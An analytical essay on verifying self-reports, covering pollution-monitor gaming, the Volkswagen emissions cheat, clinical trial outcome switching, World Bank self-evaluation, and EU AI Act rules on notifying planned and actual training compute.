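A NASA satellite passes over every day. Zou used its images to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. The satellite measures the whole column of air at about 10:30 in the morning, so it can't replace a monitor on the ground. But its limitations are the same on all six days of the cycle, and nothing in the weather or the economy is likely to repeat every six days.

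On average, the air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days, a small difference that is about the same as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap was much larger when the county had more at stake. It exceeded 7% if the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap if pollution had been far below it. Zou also found no gap around monitors that ran every day. When a six-day monitor in the EPA's network was retired, the gap around it closed because pollution rose on what used to be the monitored days.

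Factories across a whole county would find it hard to coordinate a six-day pattern. Local governments are better placed to do so, because they forecast air quality and would face the penalties. They also issue public alerts asking people to drive less and save energy on bad days. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to issue an alert on a monitored day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 alerts in the data, so it is evidence that some governments responded to the monitoring schedule, but it does not fully explain the gap.

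Every reading in this case could be accurate for its day, and the annual average would still be too low. One remedy is to run the monitors daily, but according to EPA figures from 1993, that cost about $41,000 a year per monitor, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day. Monitoring every third day might be a cheaper remedy, since the gap at sites on that schedule was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou saw some signs of gaming there too. The days could also be picked at random. The EPA avoided this because it is harder to administer, and it would help only if the local officials who run the monitors learned the date at the last moment.

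Officials can also turn a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for this by comparing gaps in monitoring data with pollution alerts. An alert shows that the local government expected bad air, so a monitor that tends to have gaps on alert days is suspicious. At one monitor in Jersey City, the share of days with a reading fell by about a third when there was an alert. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. These results give the EPA a list of places to ask about, but they don't prove intent in any single case, because dirty air and heavy use might cause real breakdowns.

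### The Volkswagen test

Volkswagen used the same weakness deliberately and on a much larger scale. Before a company could sell a car in the United States, it had to show in a laboratory test that the car met emission limits. A technician placed the car on rollers and ran it through a fixed sequence of speeds that every manufacturer knew. Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that recognised this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road.

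In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit called the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in the laboratory, so repeating that test would only have produced another pass. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, which made it hard to argue that the equipment was at fault or that no diesel could pass.

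The engineers published their results in 2014, but they didn't show why the cars behaved differently. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars, found that they still emitted too much, and kept asking questions. In September 2015, with the approval of its next models at stake, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

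The laboratory readings in Volkswagen's applications were genuine, so an inspector who checked them against the test records would have found nothing wrong. But Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, although US rules required it to, and this omission made the readings misleading about the car. The road test worked because it measured what the regulator cared about, under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test.

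### Which methods find false entries and which find missing ones

These cases involve five general methods of checking a self-report.

| Method | Does it find false entries? | Does it find missing entries? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Yes, if the reporting party can't recognise or prepare for it | Only if it covers places and times that the report leaves out |
| Third-party records | Yes | Yes, for anything the third party recorded |
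| Random inspection | Yes, with a probability that depends on the sample | Only if inspectors choose from a list that the reporting party didn't write |
| Back-checks | Yes, including those of a dishonest auditor | Not if they start from reports already submitted |
| Informants | Yes | Yes, if the informant knows what is missing |

A regulator that inspects a random half of all declared sites is very likely to find a fault that is widespread among them, but it cannot find undeclared sites this way. Inspecting random squares on a map could reveal both faults and undeclared sites, but most visits would be to places with no site. Checks of completeness therefore usually start with records kept by others, such as satellite images and data on electricity use or equipment sales, which can narrow the search.

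Informants may be the only source when an activity leaves no outside record. In 1992 the IAEA learned that Romania had secretly processed a small amount of plutonium in 1985, because the government that replaced the communist regime disclosed it. That disclosure took seven years, and most regulators can't count on a change of government to prompt one.

An organisation with a secret has reason to worry that its staff will reveal it, especially if many of them know. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of talking in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one talks that year is about 5% if five people know and about 39% if fifty do. The independence is doubtful, since colleagues share loyalties and fears, and a first informant may encourage others. Informants can also be mistaken or have a grudge, so a recipient should treat what they say as a reason to investigate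 and not as a finding.

A regulator can also discourage omissions without finding out what the missing data would have shown. On the podcast Resources Radio, Zou described how this works in the Acid Rain Program, under which American power stations report their emissions. If a station's data have too many gaps, the programme fills them with the highest value from the recent past. A station therefore gains nothing by turning off its monitor when emissions are high, and Zou said that very few readings are missing. The rule works only if the regulator knows that a reading was due. It would do nothing about a power station that the regulator had never heard of, or about a training run that an AI developer never declared.

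## Comparing what was planned with what was done

Most regulators, unlike the officials of the Acid Rain Program, don't know which results are due unless the reporting party has told them in advance. Suppose a factory tells its regulator in January that it will test five wells for solvent, and in December reports clean results from four. The regulator will know to ask about the fifth well only if it kept the January plan.

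The missing test is a deviation from the plan, but it may be innocent, since the well could have collapsed in March. The plan only gives the regulator a reason to ask. To be useful for this, the plan must be dated, so that the recipient knows the author wrote it before the results came in, and specific enough for a reader to recognise a departure from it. Old versions should stay visible after any change, and someone other than the reporting party should hold a copy. Medical researchers have been trying to meet these conditions for about two decades, and other researchers have repeatedly checked how well they succeed.

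### Why researchers register trials

A clinical trial usually has one or two primary outcomes, the main measurements researchers plan to judge the treatment by, such as the number of patients who have a heart attack within a year. It also has a longer list of secondary outcomes, such as blood pressure or days spent in hospital. By convention, a result is statistically significant if a treatment with no effect would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time.

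A useless drug tested on one outcome has a 5% chance of a significant result. With 14 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The real figure is lower because outcomes measured in the same patients tend to be correlated. Choosing the main outcome after seeing the results is called outcome switching, and it can give researchers something to report about a drug that does nothing, even though every number they publish is correct.

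Researchers register a trial by entering its design and planned outcomes in a public database that dates each entry. They are supposed to do this before the first patient enrols. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, opened in 2000, and that in 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made advance registration a condition for considering a trial for publication.

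By then there was good evidence that reports of trials often departed from the plans. In 2004 An-Wen Chan and colleagues compared trial protocols (the detailed written plans) with the resulting articles. In 51 of 82 trials (62%), the researchers had changed, omitted or introduced at least one primary outcome, according to the summary in *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports*. In a second study that year, of trials funded by the Canadian government, 42 of 48 left out at least one measure of whether the treatment worked, and 16 of 26 left out at least one measure of harm.

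Chan (2008), in *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, separated two decisions that can distort the published record: whether to publish a trial and which of its results to include. A registry helps with both, because readers can find registered trials that never led to an article and articles that don't match their registry entries.

### What COMPare found, and how the journals replied

In *COMPare*, an Oxford team (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether five of the best-known medical journals were holding researchers to their plans. The team checked all 67 trials that the journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they found none, a registry entry, and searched the article and its appendices for every outcome it listed. They applied CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that all five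 journals were listed as endorsing. CONSORT lets researchers change their outcomes if they disclose and explain the change in the article, so the team counted any declared change as correct.

The plans contained 97 primary outcomes. The articles reported 76% of these correctly, demoted a few to secondary outcomes, and left out about 20%. They included 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. The trial researchers also added new outcomes but declared only about 14% of them as new, leaving 365 undeclared, more than five per trial. The team found something that needed correcting in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journal a short, standardised letter about each.

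| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

The *BMJ* also formally corrected one trial. Editors at the other journals mostly defended what they had published. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* both said that they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of unplanned outcomes that were reported. The *New England Journal* added that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that interested readers could compare the article with the plan themselves. This comparison took the Oxford team between one and seven hours per trial. In one dispute, the editors insisted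 that the article included a result the team had listed as missing, but they had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

*The Lancet* left the trials' authors to respond. The Oxford team judged that most of those who responded misunderstood what correct reporting requires. The team knew of only two mistakes of its own among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded, and it acknowledged both.

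COMPare is a small study, and three trials are too few to show much about the *BMJ*. The team also chose not to judge whether any particular change misled doctors, so its figures measure undisclosed departures from the plan, not harm to patients. But these journals are among the most prestigious in medicine, and their editors had the plan, the article and a letter listing the differences. A journal that declines to act on such a letter gives the next author little reason to be careful.

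### Has registration reduced outcome switching?

The largest recent review of the subject, which also covers the history of the registries, pooled 89 articles published up to December 2019. Of these, 70 compared planned and published primary outcomes, in a total of 6,314 studies. An estimated 29–37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 50–75% had one in a secondary outcome. Results varied so widely between articles that a new one could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68% for primary outcomes. Many of the articles didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed the discrepancies, so these figures include some that were disclosed. There were probably few of these, because where the articles did record this, only 4–19% of studies with a discrepancy disclosed one.

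*Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, by Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, found substantive discrepancies in 24 (35%) of the 69 trials published in 2024 that researchers had registered in advance.

These figures are about half of Chan's 62%, but the samples and definitions differ too much to credit registration with the difference. The 2023 review also found no sign that later articles reported lower rates. Registration has clearly let outsiders count discrepancies, because anyone can open a registry, whereas Chan's team needed protocols.

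The evidence on motive is mixed. Among discrepancies whose direction the articles recorded, 49–66% favoured a statistically significant result. That is suspicious, but nobody knows what the share would be if researchers changed outcomes only for innocent reasons. Studies with discrepancies were no more likely than others to contain significant results. Some outcome switching must come from carelessness, or from researchers forgetting a vague registry entry they wrote years earlier.

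### What goes wrong when a condition is missing

Cristea and colleagues examined 130 trials from 2024 and found that researchers had registered only 53% in advance. Another 27 were registered late, and the median delay among late entries was 632 days. By then the researchers may have seen some of their results, so a late entry that matches the article is no evidence that they kept to a plan. For 24 of the trials without advance registration, the journal's instructions had explicitly required it. An editor can check this in a minute by comparing two dates, so the lapse is harder to excuse than a failure to match up a dozen outcomes.

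A plan to measure "pain" leaves the researchers free to choose the scale, the week, and whether to report the average score or the share of patients who improved. With three scales, four dates and two ways of summarising, they have 24 possible outcomes, all consistent with the plan. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* examined 124 studies that followed patients without assigning their treatment at random. Only 30 had specified the measurement, the way of expressing it, the summary statistic and the time point for their primary outcomes. Although most plans were less specific than this, 60 studies had still switched an outcome, and only two of those explained why. More specific plans would presumably have exposed more switches, so a low count of deviations may only mean that the plans were vague.

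Registries let researchers update their entries, which is sensible because trials change. But a reader who sees only the latest entry may be comparing the article with a plan that the researchers rewrote to fit it. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, checked every saved version of the entries for 1,746 trials at German university hospitals. In 159 trials, the primary outcome changed between the end of the trial and publication, when the researchers could have known the results. In 131, it changed after publication.

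They then read the articles for a random 292 of these trials. Primary outcomes had changed at some point in 161, mostly in details such as the timing of a measurement, but in 67 the trial's researchers had added, dropped, promoted or demoted one. In 41 trials (14% of the 292), the article matched the latest entry, and the change was visible only in the entry's history. Only two of the 161 articles mentioned any change. The raters often disagreed at first about whether an article matched its entry, partly because some articles never stated which outcome was primary, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

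Trials of COVID-19 drugs showed a more extreme version of the same pattern. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* counted 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last registry entries of 122 trials, and only 9 between the last entry and the article. A reader who compared the articles with only the last entries would have thought the researchers had followed their plans unusually closely. Many of the changes were probably justified in a fast-moving epidemic, but readers need the earlier entries to judge whether they were.

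The editors of *Annals* told the Oxford team that they relied mainly on trial protocols because registry entries could be vague or out of date. That may be right, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a pre-trial protocol that the public could read, so outsiders could not repeat the editors' check. Across all five journals, 43% of trials had such a protocol. Outside copies of a plan can also fail as a check if they differ. For one trial, the Oxford team found three different lists of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. A researcher could then claim to have followed whichever list suits the results. The 2023 review suggests naming one public document as the version of record and making every other document refer to it.

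A plan that meets all four conditions is useful only if somebody compares it with the report. In one experiment, medical journals sent their peer reviewers information about each study's registration, but discrepancies between the registrations and the published papers did not measurably fall. The reviewers already had a lot of other work. A later feasibility study instead gave one reviewer the specific job of looking for discrepancies, which seems more promising.

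### World Bank teams that rate their own projects

The World Bank lends to governments for development projects. When a project ends, the team that ran it writes a completion report and rates the outcome on a six-point scale, from highly unsatisfactory to highly satisfactory. The rating depends on how far the project achieved the objectives in its original plan, or in a formally revised one. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group then reviews the report and gives its own rating.

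The reviewers have strong formal protection from the people they assess. Kilby and Michaelowa (2016), in *What influences World Bank project evaluations?*, trace this protection to the 1970s, when the head of evaluation began reporting to the Bank's board instead of its president. Only the board can remove the head, who can never return to the part of the Bank that runs projects. According to the *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025), the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reviews every completion report, and it finished 307 reviews that financial year.

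When the two ratings differ, the reviewers' is nearly always lower. Ken Chomitz, a senior adviser at the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, reported in *Selfies in Evaluation* that reviewers downgraded about a third of outcome ratings and upgraded 2%. Upgrades should be much more common if teams and reviewers were only reading ambiguous evidence differently. The most recent figures are lower: the group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2021* reports disagreements on 18% of projects for 2019 and 15% for 2020. Chomitz's essay is undated, so it is hard to tell whether disagreements became less common or the two sources count them differently.

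Even the reviewers' rating may be generous, because they work at a desk from the team's own report and an interview with its last leader. Chomitz compared this to an auditor who checks a balance sheet without looking at the accounts underneath. After field visits, the group lowers 23% of the ratings that its desk review had approved and raises 8%, though some projects may have deteriorated in the meantime. Kilby and Michaelowa reduced the scale to satisfactory or unsatisfactory and found that the later verdict differed in 16% of 1,590 projects.

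The group does not choose projects for these visits at random. It looks for unusually good or bad results, and it visits projects sooner in countries that are popular with tourists. The comparison between countries doesn't adjust for other differences between them, but it is a good argument for choosing projects at random.

Chomitz also noticed that reviewing every project makes the self-ratings pointless, since everyone waits for the official rating. He proposed checking a sample of projects thoroughly and, if the results matched those projects' self-ratings, accepting the rest. This would require teams to define their objectives clearly and monitor them properly. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024), more than a third of projects had inadequate monitoring, so reviewers would have little evidence for a thorough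 check of many of them.

Comparing results with plans is harder when the plans have been formally revised. During the COVID-19 pandemic the World Bank restructured many projects, repurposing money, extending deadlines and revising the indicators of success. Projects that ran entirely before the pandemic averaged 4.28 out of 6, and those that ran partly or wholly during it averaged 4.27, although the evaluators had expected ratings to fall. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group credits quick adaptation and lessons from earlier crises. But ratings would also have held steady if teams had replaced hard targets with easier ones, and a rating against the revised plan can't distinguish the two explanations.

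### American agencies and their annual goals

In the United States, the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires federal agencies to set measurable goals for each year and then report what they achieved against them. An agency that misses a goal must explain why, and either say how and when it will meet the goal or explain why the goal has become impractical. A 2010 amendment also requires agencies to describe how they ensure their performance data are accurate and reliable, and to disclose the data's limitations.

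That last duty is useful because comparing a result with a goal depends on how accurately the result was measured. If an agency reports 96% against a goal of 95%, but the measurement could be off by five points, a reader can't tell whether the agency met the goal. The agency's account of its data quality is also a self-report, however. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed how a selection of agencies had carried out this duty for their priority goals, and concluded that they needed to tell the public more about the quality of their figures.

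### Do these comparisons discourage good changes of plan?

A plan can be wrong. Researchers may discover during a trial that a scale doesn't work for their patients, and a road project may need a new route after a flood. If every deviation counts against planners, they have reason to stick to a bad plan, or to write one so loose that they can never depart from it. The editors of *Annals* made this objection to COMPare, writing that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship".

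The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group interviewed 110 managers and staff and found that an excessive focus on ratings had led people to treat self-evaluation as compliance and to be less candid about what had gone wrong. Its first recommendation was to make the self-evaluation system more compatible with innovation and changes of course.

This objection does not apply to COMPare, because the Oxford team never penalised a change that researchers had declared. The team followed the same rule when it added two outcomes late in its own study and said so in the article. A researcher can meet this standard with one sentence, such as "we replaced the six-month measurement with a three-month one because too many patients had moved away." An AI developer can meet it by logging a change to its safety framework with the reason. If recipients accept such a statement as enough, they remove most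 of the pressure to stick to a bad plan.

Few researchers declare changes to their plans, because doing so invites readers to wonder whether the results prompted the change, while concealing a change rarely has any consequence. Kaplow and Shavell described this kind of choice. Here, the chance of detection is very low and there is hardly any fine. Reducing the penalty for disclosure will not achieve much, because it is already small. Journals would have to check papers more often and print a correction when they find an undeclared change.

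The Oxford team also did not judge whether the stated reasons were good, so a researcher who dropped a disappointing outcome and gave a plausible excuse would have passed. A recipient can learn more from the date of the change. If the researchers recorded it before they knew which patients had received the drug, the results can't have influenced them. A change declared only in the final article deserves much less trust, even if the stated reason is the same.

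When a plan contains a target, the recipient should also keep the original number. Suppose a project sets out to connect 10,000 homes to clean water, cuts its target to 6,000 after two years because the price of pipes has doubled, and connects 6,300. It achieved 105% of the revised target and 63% of the original. The team may well deserve praise, and a funder could easily check the price of pipes. But a funder who sees only the 105% has no reason to check, and may plan the next project on the assumption that 10,000 homes would have been feasible.

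## Reporting planned and actual training compute

Planned and actual training compute are both measured in FLOP, so a recipient can compare them as directly as the numbers of homes planned and homes connected. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report compute above a certain level, sometimes before the training run begins.

### The European duty to notify

The AI Act places extra duties on the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The provider is normally the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever it is based. If training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and therefore carries systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks. That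 period starts when the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to *Article 52*, the Commission's online copy of the provision as of 27 July 2026.

The first trigger is an outcome and the second is a plan, but the drafters did not fully distinguish them. The notification must contain the information needed to demonstrate that the requirement "has been met", which is impossible for a training run that has not started.

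In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before the large pre-training run, the stage that gives a model its general abilities. Providers can make a rough estimate because a large run takes a lot of planning and they have to set aside the chips beforehand. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider should closely monitor the compute it has used and still expects to use, and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is going to.

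This monitoring continues after release, because the Commission treats the provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that releases a model at 9×10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 2×10²⁴ to improve it has crossed the 10²⁵ threshold. If a different company modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original training compute, it becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission itself. If it can't find out or estimate the original compute, it should use a cutoff of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3×10²⁴.

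The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The latest version on the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025. Parliament and the member states amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the official text shows no change to Article 52.

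A notification should give the amount of compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how the provider estimated it. Providers file it through EU SEND, a secure platform that, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, protects the integrity and authenticity of submissions. The Commission therefore holds its own copy of a specific number, whereas most medical journals have no comparable record of a trial's planned outcomes.

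But the instructions don't require the provider to label the number as planned or actual. A notification that gives "2.3×10²⁵ FLOP" could describe a run that finished last week or one that starts next month, and it is a mixed statement unless the description of the method makes clear which. Nor do the instructions require a second figure when the run ends. The actual total should appear in the technical documentation that a provider must keep up to date, which includes computational resources according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to request this documentation to compare the plan with the outcome, whereas governments must send both declarations for a chemical plant every year.

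### Two ways to estimate compute

The Commission describes two methods. The first counts the work done by the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, and H is the maximum number of operations each could theoretically perform per second. U is utilisation, the fraction of that maximum the chips achieve on average. U is usually well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

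Developers can make mistakes with both H and U. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, or 9.89×10¹⁴ operations a second, with 16-bit numbers, and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. The Commission wants operations counted equally at any precision, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but entered the 16-bit peak would report about half the true figure. Utilisation must be the share of peak arithmetic, but some monitoring software shows the share of time a chip was busy, which can be far higher.

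The second method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to process the token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5×10¹³ = 9×10²⁴ FLOP.

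This formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. It leaves out some of the computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text to each other. According to the Commission's footnote, this omission is negligible if the model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it can take in at once. Practically any language model would pass that test. The paper cited for the formula, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, instead compares a twelfth of the number of tokens with the width of the model's layers, which is much smaller than the number of parameters. A developer that trains on very long texts could therefore pass the Commission's test and still report a figure that is noticeably too low.

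Providers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of the reported estimate. They should also document their assumptions. The margin is sensible for a run that hasn't happened yet, but wide compared with the precision of the threshold. A provider that estimates 9.9×10²⁴ does not have to notify on the basis of that estimate, even though the true figure could be almost 1.3×10²⁵ and still be within the margin.

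The two formulas can be checked against each other, because one uses chip records and the other uses data records. Suppose the chips did 1.3×10²⁵ operations but the developer reports only enough tokens to account for 9×10²⁴. Crashed jobs might explain the difference, or the chips might also have trained something else. Both sets of records still come from the developer, and proving how chips were used is a separate technical problem.

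### What counts towards the total

Under the Act, training compute includes all the compute a provider uses to improve a model before deployment, not just the main training run. The Commission's general rule is to count any compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions that the Commission may change.

| Include | No need to include |
|---|---|
| The main pre-training run and later fine-tuning | Safety evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests |
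| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer threw away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing models whose parameters the developer merged or built on | Training a larger "parent" model whose behaviour the new model learns to copy |
| Anything else that directly updates the parameters | Research and failed experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something |
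| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores the main model's answers |
| | Repeating calculations in order to save memory |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to choose the 10. But if an entire data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, it doesn't have to count any of that compute.

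These rules can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer plans a main run of 8.9×10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 2×10²⁴ to generate private synthetic data, of which it keeps a tenth. Its total is 1.1×10²⁵, so it has to notify. If it wrongly counted only the samples it kept, it would get 9.1×10²⁴ and not notify. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be hard to distinguish from other data on the internet. Read literally, this exclusion would also let the developer avoid having to notify by putting its data online, even though it can presumably recognise data it made itself.

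Leaving out evaluations makes sense, since counting them would give developers a reason to test less. The exception for parent models is harder to defend. A company could train a very large model, keep it for research, and use it to train a smaller one that it then sells. The smaller model may be much more capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can still designate such a model as carrying systemic risk, but it would have to learn about it some other way.

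### A run that outgrew its estimate

Suppose a developer plans to train a model on 5,000 chips with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s each, for 55 days at 38% utilisation. Fifty-five days is 4,752,000 seconds, so the estimate is

5,000 × 4,752,000 × 9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.38 ≈ 8.9×10²⁴ FLOP

With the 30% margin, the range is 6.3×10²⁴ to 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP. The chips then reach 42% utilisation, which is higher than expected, and the developer notices this by day 10. On day 40, it decides to extend the run to 70 days. The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 56 and ends at 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP, 41% above the estimate.

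| Day | What the developer knows | Expected total, in FLOP | Deadline if the duty arises now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The plan is 55 days at 38% | 8.9×10²⁴ | None on this estimate |
| 10 | Utilisation is 42% | 9.9×10²⁴ | Day 24 |
| 40 | The run will last 70 days | 1.3×10²⁵ | Day 54 |
| 56 | The total has passed 10²⁵ | 1.3×10²⁵ | Day 70 |

The developer knew from day 40 that the total would pass 10²⁵, so it had to notify by day 54, two days before the model crossed the threshold. If the duty had arisen only at the crossing on day 56, the developer could have waited until day 70, when the run finished.

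There is a good argument for day 10. The expected total was still below the threshold, but an overrun of 18 hours would have pushed it over. The Commission's test is whether the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. Fine-tuning also counts, and very few companies sell a model without fine-tuning it after the main run. Unless this developer intended to use less than about 1.3×10²³ FLOP on everything besides the main run, it could foresee on day 10 that the total would pass 10²⁵.

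One could argue that the duty to notify arose before training started, because the upper end of the range was already above the 10²⁵ threshold. If every value in that range were equally likely, the chance of exceeding the threshold would be about 30%. I doubt that this makes a crossing "reasonably likely". The Commission also tells providers to compare the estimated value with the threshold, not the top of its margin, though a cautious developer would notify anyway.

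The original estimate may have been honest despite the large deviation. The higher utilisation alone would have left the total just under 10²⁵, and the decision to train for longer pushed it over. But a developer that always meant to train for 70 days would have produced the same records of chip use. Its honest estimate, even at 38% utilisation, would have been 1.1×10²⁵, and it should have notified before it started. To tell the two developers apart, the AI Office would need evidence of what the developer intended at the time, such as how long it had reserved the chips, since a 75-day reservation would be hard to reconcile with a plan for a shorter run.

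The Commission has no copy of the 55-day plan, since a provider whose estimate is below the threshold files nothing. The developer holds the record that would show when the duty arose, and could rewrite it. An easy remedy would be to have providers file any estimate above 5×10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold, before training. Most of those filings would need no response, and the AI Office would have a dated plan to compare with the result.

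### Contesting the classification

A provider that notifies the Commission can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and does not carry systemic risk. The provider has to supply the evidence, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

If the model is not finished, much of that evidence will be a forecast. The Commission accepts forecast benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses, as well as actual ones. In a scaling analysis, the developer trains several small models with increasing amounts of compute, measures how their scores improve, and extends the curve to the size of the planned model. The Commission can examine these results before the planned model exists, although the forecast may miss abilities that only appear at large scale. The Commission also strongly advises providers to supply details such as the number of parameters and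 the tools the model is expected to use.

The developer in the example might well succeed. A model has "high-impact capabilities" only if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and that standard rises as models improve. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. The leading developers probably use well over 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026.

A provider can't avoid classification by arguing that its model will refuse dangerous requests or that a filter will block them, whether those safeguards are planned or already in place. The Commission reasons that such a model still poses the risk that the extra duties are meant to manage. The rule also removes a temptation for providers to overpromise on safeguards.

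If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end. But the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the information behind the decision turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision, so a provider that forecast a mediocre model can face the extra duties again if the finished model is excellent.

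### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, and providers already training a model above the threshold on that date had two weeks to notify. Providers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can also classify the model on its own initiative.

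Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect. The office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers and saw the process firsthand, so 24 August may be the more reliable date.

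According to Mondaq, one set of requests dealt with safety, security and external evaluations, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither set was about compute notifications. As of 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) noted that the requests did not in themselves establish a violation. No public case has yet tested when a provider "knew" that its model would cross the threshold.

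The AI Office could still learn of a missing notification. Mätzler mentions a new whistleblower tool, and an employee who works on a large training run would probably know its approximate size. A provider that kept quiet about its compute would also risk a fine if the office requested the information and it gave an incorrect or misleading answer. But under the exemption for open-source models, a provider that releases its model under a free licence does not have to keep technical documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. If it wrongly concludes that its model is below the threshold, it may have no official record of the compute that would correct the mistake.

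The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. No such list appears to be public yet. A public list would let outsiders help find missing models, because a researcher who estimated that a model had used 5×10²⁵ FLOP could check whether the list included it.

### The lapsed American rules

The United States planned to collect more information about training plans than the EU does. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which set the 10²⁶ threshold, told the Commerce Department to require companies to report their "ongoing or planned activities" in developing models above that threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

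In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. A company would have reported any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, including some about safety test results. Once a company had reported, it would also have had to say so in any later quarter when it had nothing new to report, much as British chemical sites do.

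The proposal also covered acquiring computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training, or about 100,000 of the chips in the example. The bureau could have compared planned runs with the hardware available for them, and hardware is harder to hide than intentions are.

Under a quarterly timetable, a company could decide on a 70-day run just after filing one report and finish it before the next was due, so the bureau would learn of the run only after it had ended. The European deadline of two weeks handles that case better, but it gives no regular view of what a company expects to do over the next six months.

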